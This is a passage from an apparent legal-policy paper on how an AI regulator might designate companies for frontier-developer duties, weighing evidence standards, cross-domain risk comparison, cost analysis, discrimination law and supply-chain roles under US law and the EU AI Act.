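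The agency should first have testers measure how often safeguards fail, because this is relatively cheap. Nobody can count would-be attackers as directly. Records of suspended accounts and reports from police and security companies would help, but they miss people who were never caught. Attackers may also favour weakly protected models, so Firm A could attract more of them than its size suggests. The case for designation would be much easier to make if Firm A published its model's weights, since users could then remove the safeguards and Firm A could no longer suspend anyone.

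### Should the standard be lower?

The precautionary argument is that an agency should not have to find a catastrophic risk more likely than not. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a class's models are dangerous. If they are, the class adds a 5 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. If they are not, it adds nothing. The average is 15 deaths a year. An agency that had to find the danger more likely than not could not designate this class, but it might be able to designate one that would certainly cause two deaths a year.

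Waiting for better evidence may not help, because for some harms the first convincing evidence would be a disaster. The international expert group that Bommasani and colleagues quote describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared if AI abilities suddenly improve.

Opponents can reply that a low standard would cover almost everyone. Stevens made this point about OSHA's policy, which could have led to costly rules for thousands of suspected carcinogens, with little benefit to workers. An agency that needed only a suspicion could designate most AI developers, because every dangerous use of a capable model is hard to rule out. The agency would also have less reason to investigate, and a court would have little to check.

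Better drafting would solve part of the problem. In the example, officials could multiply the two probabilities and find that the class presents a 1.5 percent yearly chance of 1,000 deaths. That risk is still serious, even after accounting for their doubts. The Benzene opinion does not clearly allow this approach, because it required OSHA to find that a significant risk was more likely than not. A legislature could resolve this by telling the agency to include scientific uncertainty in its estimate of the risk.

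A legislature could also require less evidence for lighter obligations. The law that the EPA used against asbestos let the agency order companies to test a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit accepted that this required only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspicion. An AI statute could similarly let an agency require testing and incident reports on reasonable cause, but require a preponderance of the evidence for audits and a published safety framework. Firm A would have to submit its model for testing before the agency could prove the model dangerous, and the results would provide much of the evidence for or against a full designation.

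## Comparing public-safety, civil-rights and economic risks

In the sample finding for Firm A's class, the agency compared one cyberattack risk with another. It has no such common measure for the other two firms. Firm B's software may reject job applicants unfairly, and Firm C's model may mislead 400 banks at once, but the model clause tests both by whether the risk is "comparable to that presented by frontier developers". For Firm B, an agency applying the test literally would have to work out how many unfair rejections are as bad as a small chance of a mass-casualty attack.

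### Three kinds of risk

A public-safety risk is the chance that a company's AI will contribute to deaths, serious injuries or physical destruction that would not have happened otherwise. For frontier developers, it is mostly the chance of a single rare, very large event.

The size of a civil-rights risk depends on how many people are likely to lose equal treatment or opportunity because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic, and on how much each of them loses. Suppose Firm B's software wrongly rejects 5 percent of applicants in general, but 7 percent of the 4.5 million who apply each year from one minority group. The 2-point excess affects 90,000 people a year. Each loses a chance at one job, and few will ever find out why. The other wrongful rejections also do harm, but all applicants face that risk equally, so it is a product fault rather than a civil-rights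 problem.

An economic risk is the chance of losses that spread beyond a company and its customers through credit, prices or jobs. How the losses cluster matters as much as their average size. Suppose each of Firm C's 400 banks has a 1 percent chance every year of making a serious lending error. If every bank uses its own model, about four a year make such an error, and the rest can still serve their borrowers. If they all use Firm C's model, the average is still four a year, but all 400 banks make the same error together in one year out of 100, and none do in the other 99.

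Job losses are harder to fit into the definition. If an AI service replaces 200,000 call-centre workers, the workers lose income while the service's customers pay less. Some people would call that a risk to the economy, and others ordinary technological change. The model clause doesn't settle whether it counts, so a legislature that wants an agency to regulate job losses should say so in the statute.

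### Four meanings of "comparable"

The agency could take "comparable" to mean equal expected harm, the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. Suppose frontier developers together present a 2 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and Firm A's class presents a 1.5 percent chance. The averages are 20 and 15 deaths a year, which most people would call comparable. But the agency can't apply this method to Firm B until someone decides how to weigh a rejection against a death. The method also treats a 2 percent yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as no worse than 20 certain deaths a year, although a single disaster can overwhelm hospitals and emergency services in a way that scattered deaths do not.

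Under an **equal worst case** reading, Firm A would qualify if its model could help with the same attacks as a frontier model, however unlikely they were. This reading is the easiest to apply, but it is also the worst. The agency could designate most of the industry, because almost any capable model has some terrible possible use, yet it could never designate Firm B, because the harm Firm B causes isn't fatal.

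A third possible test is **equal need for the same duties**. The agency would ask whether safety frameworks, incident reports and audits would do about as much good at the new companies as they do at frontier developers. This suits the clause's purpose, since designation imposes only those duties. It fits the wording less well, because a class of companies could be extremely dangerous and still fail the test if the duties would not help.

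Finally, the agency could look for **equal seriousness in each risk's own domain**, meaning that Firm B's class threatens civil rights as seriously as frontier developers threaten public safety. This reading gives effect to the words "civil rights", which would have almost none if only deaths counted. A stricter grammatical reading would compare Firm B's civil-rights risk with that of frontier developers. But frontier developers mostly do not decide who gets a job, so that baseline may be very low, and thousands of ordinary employers could exceed it.

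| Meaning of "comparable" | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal expected harm | Yes, on the figures above | Depends on the weight of a rejection | Depends on the likely loan losses |
| Equal worst case | Yes, if its model can help with the same attacks | No | Perhaps, if all 400 banks fail together |
| Equal need for the same duties | Mostly yes | Not as the duties now stand | Partly |
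| Equal seriousness in its own domain | Yes | Yes, if few companies harm as many applicants | Yes, if banks have few other suppliers |

The best choice is to judge how serious a risk is within its own domain, and to designate a company only if the duties are also needed. The agency could then consider public-safety, civil-rights and economic risks, but could not designate a dangerous company when the duties would serve no purpose. A court would have some trouble reading both conditions into the single word "comparable", so the legislature should write them out.

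### Article 7 of the EU AI Act

Article 7 of the EU AI Act contains a test of this kind. It lets the European Commission add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk AI systems. The Commission must find that the new use falls within an area the annex already covers, such as employment or essential services, and that it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights "equivalent to, or greater than" the risk from systems on the list. This procedure is separate from the one for designating powerful models.

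Hiring and consumer credit are already on the list, so the Commission would not need Article 7 for Firm B or Firm C. Software that prices home insurance would be a more likely addition, because the annex covers only life and health insurance. Either the Parliament or the Council can block an addition, a kind of veto that the US Constitution does not allow either house of Congress.

The Commission must consider eleven criteria. The table applies them to Firms A and B as a US agency might if its statute used the same list.

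| Criterion | Firm A's model | Firm B's screening |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | General use; attackers would be misusing it | Deciding which applicants an employer sees |
| Extent of use | A million users | 30 million applicants a year |
| Data | Attacks may need no personal data | Work histories, perhaps health or ethnic origin |
| Autonomy and human override | Depends on the tools it can use | High where nobody checks a rejection |
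| Harm so far, or documented concerns | Mainly test results | Studies of past decisions |
| Possible extent of harm | Many deaths in one attack | 90,000 people in one group |
| Dependence on the outcome | Victims cannot choose to avoid it | Applicants usually cannot opt out |
| Imbalance of power | Victims may never have dealt with Firm A | Large, between employer and job seeker |
| Whether anyone can reverse the harm | No | Hard to reverse, by the Act's own rule |
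| Benefits | A strong model at a low price | Faster and cheaper hiring |
| Existing law | Punishes attackers afterwards | Forbids discrimination |

Under the Act, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. Article 7 covers only those harms, so the criterion on reversing harm always weighs in favour of listing a system. The criterion on existing law is more demanding because it excludes claims for damages, so a right to sue after losing a job does not count as a reason to leave a system off the list.

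Article 7 does not weight the criteria or specify which listed system is the baseline. A company could argue for using the most dangerous system as the baseline, and the Commission could argue for the least dangerous. Article 7 also leaves out the economy, so the Commission could consider Firm C's treatment of borrowers but not the danger to the banking system.

The test for removing a use is stricter than the test for adding one. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses any significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. A use that would be too safe to add today may therefore still have to stay on the list. The duties for Annex III systems begin on December 2, 2027, so companies have little experience yet with the cost of being listed.

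### Putting a price on each harm

Money is the only scale on which an agency could compare all three kinds of harm, and White House requirements push federal agencies to use it. Agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993 (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). OMB, the White House budget office, set out good practice for these assessments in Circular A-4 (OMB 2003). The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023, and *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House 2025) ordered OMB to bring the 2003 version back. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (White House 2025) sets out what independent agencies must do under the same system, so the FTC, as an independent agency, would have to comply too. These requirements don't apply to state agencies, though many have their own.

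Economists value preventing a death by looking at what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses $14.2 million as the value of a statistical life for analyses with a 2025 base year.

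At about $14.2 million per death, 50 deaths come to $710 million. The other threshold in the frontier statutes, $1 billion in property damage, equals about 70 deaths. The two thresholds are reasonably close, so a legislator who accepts one has little reason to object to the other. The statutes are less consistent about injuries, since more than 50 serious injuries also count as a catastrophe. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, 50 of them come to only $71 million.

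The harm Firm C could cause is also fairly easy to price. If banks lend $200 billion a year on its model's advice, a flaw that raises defaults by one percentage point would cost them $1 billion, assuming they recover half of each bad loan. The agency would still have to estimate how far that loss would spread to other lenders and borrowers.

The dollar value of Firm B's risk depends almost entirely on which harms the agency decides to count. Suppose the average rejected applicant had a 1-in-20 chance of getting the job, and the job was worth $10,000 more than the next-best option. Each wrongful rejection then costs $500, and 90,000 of them cost $45 million a year. On the earlier assumptions, frontier developers cause an average of 20 deaths a year, worth $284 million, so Firm B's risk is about a sixth of theirs. The two would be equal if each rejection cost about $3,200. Congress lets the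 victim of intentional job discrimination by a very large employer recover up to $300,000 in compensatory and punitive damages. At $300,000 each, 90,000 rejections would cost $27 billion, nearly 100 times the frontier figure.

A more serious problem is that a standard analysis adds up gains and losses across everyone. When discrimination denies one applicant a job, another gets it, so most of the $45 million would count as a transfer between applicants. The only net loss would come from employers sometimes hiring a worse candidate. An economist could therefore apply the method correctly and conclude that discrimination against 90,000 people costs society almost nothing.

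*Justifying Redistributive Regulations* (Lienke 2023) explains the traditional defence of this indifference. Agencies should make the total as large as possible, and Congress can use taxes and benefits to share it out fairly. Lienke replies that the defence fails when an agency is writing the rules of a benefit programme, because those rules are how Congress shares things out. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, who also find the required analysis unhelpful for tax and transfer rules. The defence is weaker still for discrimination, because a tax credit might replace an applicant's lost wages but would not give the applicant equal treatment.

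The 2023 guidance let agencies give extra weight to gains for people with low incomes. Under the restored version, agencies should describe who gains and who loses separately from the totals. Kenkel, an economist who commented on the revision, expects the underlying dispute between economic efficiency and a broader idea of social welfare to continue whichever version is in force.

Executive Order 13563, which the official question-and-answer guide *Regulatory Impact Analysis* quotes, allows federal agencies to discuss equity, human dignity and fairness in words when they cannot quantify them. An agency could therefore report Firm B's 90,000 rejections beside the dollar figures without putting a dollar value on them, though officials and judges may still look mainly at the dollar figures.

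Even the dollar value assigned to a death is disputed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had valued a child's life at twice an adult's, but dropped the practice in a Federal Register notice (2026). Estimates also depend on the interest rate that agencies use to convert future harms into present money. The 2023 guidance used 2 percent, and the 2003 version uses 3 and 7 percent. Preventing a $1 billion loss 20 years from now is worth $673 million today at 2 percent and $258 million at 7 percent. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that experts object to the government restoring the old guidance without the peer review they believe the law requires. The choice of rate hardly matters for Firm A, because an attack within the next two or three years has almost the same present value at any of these rates. It would matter more for slow effects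 on jobs.

Supporters of assigning money values to harms can fairly answer that every designation weighs one harm against another, and that a published price at least lets people see how. That argument is persuasive when the agency compares two developers' risks of causing deaths, or a duty's cost with the bank losses it prevents. It is much less persuasive for ranking Firm B against Firm A, because the estimate can move from almost nothing to $27 billion without any change in the facts.

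### Separate thresholds for each domain

The legislature could avoid the common scale by writing a separate threshold for each kind of harm into the statute, much as the sample classes for cyberattacks, hiring and lending would do by rule. It could keep 50 deaths in one incident for public safety and 200 dependent banks for the economy. For civil rights, it might choose unequal error rates that affect more than 50,000 people a year in one protected group. Firm B and Firm C would then both qualify, and neither the agency nor a judge would have to compare harm to banks with harm to job applicants.

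Choosing the numbers still requires comparing the risks. A legislature that picks 50,000 rejections has in effect decided that they deserve the same response as a risk of 50 deaths. That is a value judgment, and elected legislators have a better claim to make it than agency staff do.

A company just below all three lines is a harder problem. The Clean Air Act's programme for hazardous air pollutants, which the U.S. Supreme Court describes in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), offers a partial answer. It automatically covers a factory that emits more than 10 tons a year of one pollutant or more than 25 tons of several combined. The second test catches a factory that emits 10 tons or less of each pollutant but a lot in total. An agency can't add rejections to deaths as it adds tons of pollutants, but a statute could let it designate a company that reaches, say, 80 percent of any two lines.

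### Reasoned comparison without numbers

The agency could also compare the risks in words, using a list of criteria as the Commission does under Article 7. It might find that Firm B's software affects more people than almost any other private hiring system, that they cannot realistically avoid it, and that its extra errors fall on one minority group. It might weigh against this that nobody is physically hurt, most applicants can try elsewhere, and discrimination law gives some of them a remedy. It might still conclude that the harm to equal opportunity is comparable because it is among the most serious that any AI system causes.

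A list of criteria can include facts that a price leaves out, such as whether people can avoid the system, but a long list can support almost any conclusion. Officials who wanted to spare Firm B could use the same facts and stress that applicants can apply elsewhere.

To reduce that freedom, the agency should be required to compare each class with named benchmarks, such as a frontier developer whose risk it has already assessed, and to state which facts would have changed its decision. A judge could then see whether it had treated similar companies alike. Companies would still find the result harder to predict than under a threshold. The strongest combination is a statutory threshold for each domain, a reasoned comparison for companies near the threshold, and an estimate in money of what the duties would cost.

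### When the agency must consider cost

A comparable risk may still not justify the cost of regulating it. *Michigan v. EPA*, on which the judge in the MetLife case relied, is the main case on whether an agency may ignore cost when it decides whom to regulate. Congress had told the EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided that cost was irrelevant at that stage, though it estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and bring $4 million to $6 million in measurable benefits from cutting the hazardous pollutants.

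The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the EPA. Justice Scalia compared the agency's position to deciding that a Ferrari is an appropriate purchase without considering cost, because one can consider it later when choosing the sound system. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the EPA had considered cost many times when it set the limits. But she agreed that ignoring cost entirely would have been unreasonable, so the justices disagreed mainly about when the EPA had to consider it.

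The same law has a different test for factories below the 10- and 25-ton thresholds. The EPA must regulate such a factory if it "presents a threat of adverse effects to human health or the environment" that warrants regulation. This structure is very close to designation, since large sources are covered automatically and the agency can add smaller ones because of the danger they pose. The majority contrasted this narrower test with the broad word "appropriate". It also kept to a 2001 decision that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

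An AI agency could therefore argue that cost has no place in a finding of comparable risk. That argument is sound, but it applies only to the finding. The model clause says the agency "may" designate after making the finding, so whether to designate is a second decision, and a court would probably expect the agency to consider cost there. The agency should separate the two steps, first finding the risk and then explaining why the duties are worth their cost.

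The agency would not need to assign a monetary value to every risk, because the Court in *Michigan v. EPA* did not require a formal analysis that does this for each advantage and disadvantage. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case places it among four recent decisions on cost. In the three earlier decisions, the Court once read a statute to forbid considering cost and twice let an agency consider it.

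The EPA's wider analysis put the rule's benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion a year, mostly from the side benefit of removing other pollutants with the same equipment. The majority refused to rely on that figure because the EPA had not used it to justify its decision to regulate. If audits of Firm A would also reduce fraud and privacy breaches, the agency has to say so when it designates the class, because it cannot add that justification later in court.

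Justice Thomas, writing separately, warned that a word as broad as "appropriate" lets an agency choose which policy goals to pursue, such as public health, a clean environment or economic security. The model clause lists three subjects without ranking them, so it would invite the same complaint.

### Measuring unequal treatment

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that screens out more of one group, unless the employer can show it is job-related and necessary to the business. Disparate impact matters more for Firm B, because software can disadvantage a group without anybody intending it. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

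Under the four-fifths rule, a rough test, federal enforcement agencies have generally treated a group's pass rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose Firm B's software passes 20 percent of applicants in general, and the extra wrongful rejections lower the minority group's rate to 18 percent. The ratio is 90 percent, so the software would satisfy the rule. It would fail only if the group's rate dropped below 16 percent, which would mean more than 180,000 lost opportunities a year.

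The rule uses a ratio, so it ignores scale. An employer that accepts five of ten men and three of ten women fails it because the women's acceptance rate is 60 percent of the men's, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Firm B's gap, across 30 million applicants, is nearly 100 times the variation that chance would typically produce. The guidelines containing the rule do allow agencies to act on smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant. For designation, the number of people affected is a better measure than the ratio.

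Federal policy has turned against disparate impact since 2025. In April 2025, an executive order directed agencies to stop using it as far as the law allows. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told staff to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. ESG Dive (2026) describes the EEOC's priorities as closely aligned with the administration's agenda.

The Uniform Guidelines may soon be rescinded. Four agencies adopted them in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that their approach to disparate impact was inconsistent with Title VII, and on July 31 the federal personnel office removed references to them from its own rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its plan to rescind them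 to the White House for review. The National Law Review (2026) lists projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for it to take effect.

Agencies may also lose relevant data. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending a form on which larger employers have reported the sex and race of their workers every year since 1966. The EEOC argued that it did not need the data to enforce the law, that the burden outweighed the benefit, and that the requirement might promote discrimination. The form counts employees, not applicants, so it could not reveal Firm B's gap directly, but it could help an agency see whether employers' workforces changed after they began using the software.

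Ogletree Deakins (2026) points out that the EEOC's agenda states what the agency intends and does not change existing law. Disparate impact remains in Title VII until Congress removes it, and rejected applicants can still sue. But a federal agency under the present administration would be very unlikely to designate Firm B because of unequal pass rates, so state agencies are more likely to use such a power.

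Critics of disparate impact argue that comparing pass rates pushes employers towards hiring by quota, and that groups of applicants may differ in their qualifications. An agency could answer most of that criticism by comparing wrongful rejections among equally qualified people, which the figure of 90,000 measures. That evidence is harder to collect, but any disparity it showed would be one that both sides should recognise as unfair.

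### Whether existing law already does the job

Frontier duties are worth adding only if other laws leave a substantial part of the risk in place. A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act applies this idea to AI inside regulated products such as machinery, to avoid duplicate duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must act by August 2, 2027, and it may limit particular duties only if overall protection does not fall. A designation statute could usefully adopt this duty-by-duty comparison, because another law might make an audit unnecessary while leaving a good case for incident reports.

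Existing law forbids the harm Firm B could cause but does little to detect it. An applicant rejected automatically cannot see how the software treated others, and a lawsuit normally starts with someone who suspects discrimination. Applicants can sometimes sue the supplier as well as the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a hiring-software company could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. Colorado's notices and explanations will help individuals from January, but one person's explanation does not reveal a 2-point gap across millions of people.

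The EEOC could not fill this gap by itself. The EEOC (2026) states that Title VII lets it make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. It could perhaps require companies like Firm B to report pass rates by group, if they count as employment agencies. It would need a new statute to order them to publish a risk framework or change their software.

Firm C already faces much closer supervision. Fair-lending law covers its loans, and bank regulators examine the 400 banks and can examine many of the companies that serve them. If the shared model endangered the whole financial system, the Financial Stability Oversight Council could also consider Firm C. But fair-lending enforcement has weakened, since the CFPB proposed in November 2025 to end disparate-impact claims under its credit rules. The case for new duties would be strongest where supervisors look at one bank at a time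 and nobody checks for an error that all 400 share.

Criminal law covers people who might use Firm A's model to attack a hospital, but it acts mainly after the attack. Firm A has no duties under the frontier statutes, so of the three firms, its existing duties fall furthest short of the danger.

### Whether frontier duties would reduce the risk

Frontier duties fit Firm A with few changes. Testing for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased weights would address the attacks that justified its designation. These measures would help much less if Firm A had already published the weights.

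The benefit of auditing Firm B depends on what the auditor examines. If compliance costs $800,000 a year and an audit of error rates leads Firm B to halve the 2-point gap, the audit spares 45,000 people a year at about $18 each. If the auditor instead checks whether Firm B follows a framework on biological weapons and loss of control, compliance costs the same but spares no one. Designating Firm B under today's frontier duties would therefore be hard to defend in court, even if the agency had proved that Firm B's risk was comparable.

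Incident reporting is probably the most useful duty for Firm C. If one bank noticed that the model was underestimating defaults and Firm C had to report it within 72 hours, regulators could warn the other 399 banks before they made many more bad loans. Rules on keeping model weights secret would achieve very little, because Firm C built its product on a model that anyone can download.

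## Entities with more than one role

Firm C fine-tunes a model, uses it in its own lending and sells it to 400 banks, so a duty that suits one part of its business may make no sense in another. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that companies often hold several roles at once under the EU's AI Act. A designation rule therefore has to state which companies it covers and which of their activities carry duties.

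### Eight roles

The roles differ mainly in what the company controls.

- An original developer trains a model and chooses its data and safeguards. Firm A is one, although its model learned from another model's outputs.
- A downstream modifier changes a model that someone else trained.
- A host stores the model or runs it on its own servers.
- An integrator builds the model into a product, such as lending software.
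- A reseller passes the product on unchanged, sometimes under its own brand.
- A deployer uses the product in its work, for example to decide on loans.
- An internal user runs a model inside its own business, perhaps before anyone outside has access.
- An affiliate controls one of these companies, is under its control, or has the same owner. It may do nothing with AI itself.

Firm C is a modifier, an integrator and a deployer. It is also a host if the banks reach the model through its servers. Firm B, which screens job applicants with a licensed model, is an integrator and a deployer.

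Some cases are hard to classify. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository is still the model's provider, the EU AI Act's term for whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the customer picks the data but the developer keeps the weights, and the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be important in deciding which of them modified the model. The Commission also treats purely internal use as putting a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A bank that built a general-purpose model only to judge its own loan applications could therefore be a provider.

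### Covering the company or the activity

A rule can assign duties by status, so that they apply to the whole company once it belongs to the class. The state frontier laws tend toward this approach, because a "large frontier developer" is a kind of company and its framework must cover all its frontier models. Alternatively, a rule can assign duties by activity, as the EU mostly does, so that a company has one set of duties for the system it sells and another for the system it uses.

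Duties based on a company's status are simpler to apply and harder to evade. A company can't escape its duties by moving risky work from a released product to an internal one, and its senior managers can't claim that the problem belonged to another division. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples of risks that come from no single model, such as a saboteur on the staff, also support placing duties on the whole company. The drawback is wasted effort. If only one of Firm C's 30 AI tools assessed borrowers, an auditor would still have to examine the others, including one that answers questions about opening hours.

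Under an activity rule, the duty goes to a company that can perform it, and companies that do the same thing have the same duties. The rule is weakest at the handover between companies. If Firm C's model misjudged borrowers, Firm C could blame the original developer's training data, the developer could reply that it never intended the model for lending, and each bank could say it relied on Firm C.

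A combination of AI systems can be unsafe even when every company involved does its job. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital that links four AI systems from different vendors. One rates patients' risk before surgery. Another uses that rating to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The vendor of the risk-rating system then updates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The update also slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it.

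A mixture of the two approaches works best. Testing, reporting and notice requirements should depend on the activity. A few duties make sense only for a whole company, such as protecting whistleblowers and naming a senior manager responsible for AI risk.

### Who can perform each duty

| Duty | Role with the most control | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Original developer for the model's abilities; integrator for the product; deployer for its use | Known limits and faults from each supplier |
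| Model evaluation | Original developer before release; modifier after each change; deployer for results on real people | The earlier version and its test results |
| Securing model weights | Anyone holding a copy: developer, modifier or host | Warnings of security flaws |
| Incident reporting | Deployer for the harm; host or integrator for patterns across customers | Complaints, logs and fault reports |
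| Audit | Each company for its own records | Contracts that give the auditor access to suppliers |
| Notice to affected people | Deployer | A plain explanation of the output from the integrator |

A reseller that makes no changes should have to do little more than pass on instructions and warnings, and an affiliate with no AI business should have no duties.

In its safety framework, Firm B can describe how it sets the cut-off score for applicants, who checks the rejections, and what error rate would make it stop using the system, but not how its supplier trained the model.

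**Evaluation** has to happen more than once because each company has different information. The original developer can test the model with its safeguards switched off, which customers usually can't do. But it doesn't know what cut-off Firm B will choose, and a higher cut-off may reject far more people from one group.

The duty to **secure weights** is pointless for a deployer that uses the model online and never holds a copy. But a host has to stop intruders from altering its copy, even if the model is open-weight. Someone who changed the weights on Firm C's servers could change the loan decisions of 400 banks.

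A deployer is usually the first to hear of a harm but may mistake it for an isolated case. If six banks each complain to Firm C, their supplier, about a strange refusal, only Firm C can see the pattern. Deployers should therefore report faults to the supplier, and the supplier should report them to the regulator and warn its other customers.

An **audit** would have to cover both the supplier and the deployer to capture the supplier's test records and how people use the product. **Notice** is the easiest duty to assign, because the deployer already deals with the applicant. If Firm C also wrote to the banks' applicants, each applicant would get two letters about the same decision.

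### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 of the EU AI Act deals with companies that change roles. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, design it for human oversight, and carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A deployer has lighter duties. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a deployer, distributor or importer can take on a provider's duties if it:

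- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must still give the new provider information and technical help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

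A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses the software to choose staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds a tool that analyses video interviews. It has probably become the provider. Its status is less clear if it only extends the software to all its vacancies, retrains it on recent applications, or lowers the cut-off score in the vendor's settings menu.

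In these cases, a vendor whose original assessment covered a later change keeps the responsibility, while one that wrote a narrower assessment may pass it to its customers. A US rule should not let the vendor's assessment decide who is responsible. Colorado's repealed AI Act offers a better starting point. According to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*, the Act treated a company that intentionally and substantially modified a system as a developer, especially if the change created a new risk of discrimination.

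A company can also become a provider without making any technical change. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company connects a general-purpose chat system to a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. Using the system for hiring makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. Firm B would be in the same position in the EU. It is uncertain whether a company also becomes a provider if its personnel staff merely ask an AI office assistant to summarise CVs.

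The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026 that would settle part of this. Mayer Brown explains that a system that makes a specific recommendation or evaluation has a "decisive role", while one that points a person to relevant data may only do preparatory work. Under the draft, a supplier that presents its system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, is offering a high-risk system. It would therefore be the provider from the start, and an employer that used the system for hiring would not have changed its purpose. datalawgy adds that an exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the supplier's marketing promotes the excluded use.

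Article 25 fits AI agents badly because it assumes that somebody chose the system's new purpose. Schnurr considers an agent that has access to a company's systems and carries out part of a high-risk task nobody assigned to it. A US rule could place responsibility on the company that gave the agent access, since that company can also withdraw it.

Companies have little experience with these rules because the duties for employment and credit systems do not start until December 2027. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification and responsibilities along the supply chain.

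### The one-third rule for modified models

Article 25 concerns AI systems, meaning finished products. A company that modifies the general-purpose model inside a system faces a separate test. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

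Modifiers often don't know how much compute training the original model took. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Suppose Firm C fine-tuned its model with 5×10^22 operations, which would cost about $70,000 at the computing prices assumed earlier.

| Original model | Threshold for the modifier | Is Firm C the model's provider? |
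|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, 2×10^26 operations | 6.7×10^25 | No |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3×10^24 | No |
| No systemic risk, 6×10^24 operations | 2×10^24 | No |
| No systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3×10^22 | Yes |

Firm C would have to spend about $93 million fine-tuning the largest of these models before it became the provider, while $70,000 is enough for a much smaller model of unknown origin. The fallback gives modifiers a good reason to choose models whose developers publish their training compute, but it can also impose duties on a company because someone else's records are incomplete.

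The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would have been stricter for modifiers of large models doing the same work. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold will exclude most fine-tuning, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet it.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects public safety. A developer can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the result may be far more dangerous than a version trained with much more compute to write better Portuguese. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the developer that removed the safeguards as a provider because it significantly changed the systemic risk. A US rule should explicitly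 cover any modifier that removes safeguards or adds a dangerous ability, however much compute it used.

A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

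The fallback for models with systemic risk depends on the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would raise the fallback tenfold, to 3.3×10^25.

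Crossing the one-third threshold can change a company's regulator. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 75*, as amended in 2026, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. Firm C didn't make its model, so national authorities would supervise its lending software. If Firm C retrained the model heavily enough to become the model's provider, supervision could move to the AI Office, although an exception for some systems from financial institutions might keep it with a national financial regulator.

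### Affiliates

The state frontier laws count affiliates' revenue toward a developer's revenue threshold but impose no duties on the affiliates. This is sensible, since a developer with a rich parent company can afford an audit, while an affiliate that runs hotels has no frontier models to audit. An investor with a 30 percent stake and no control is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count.

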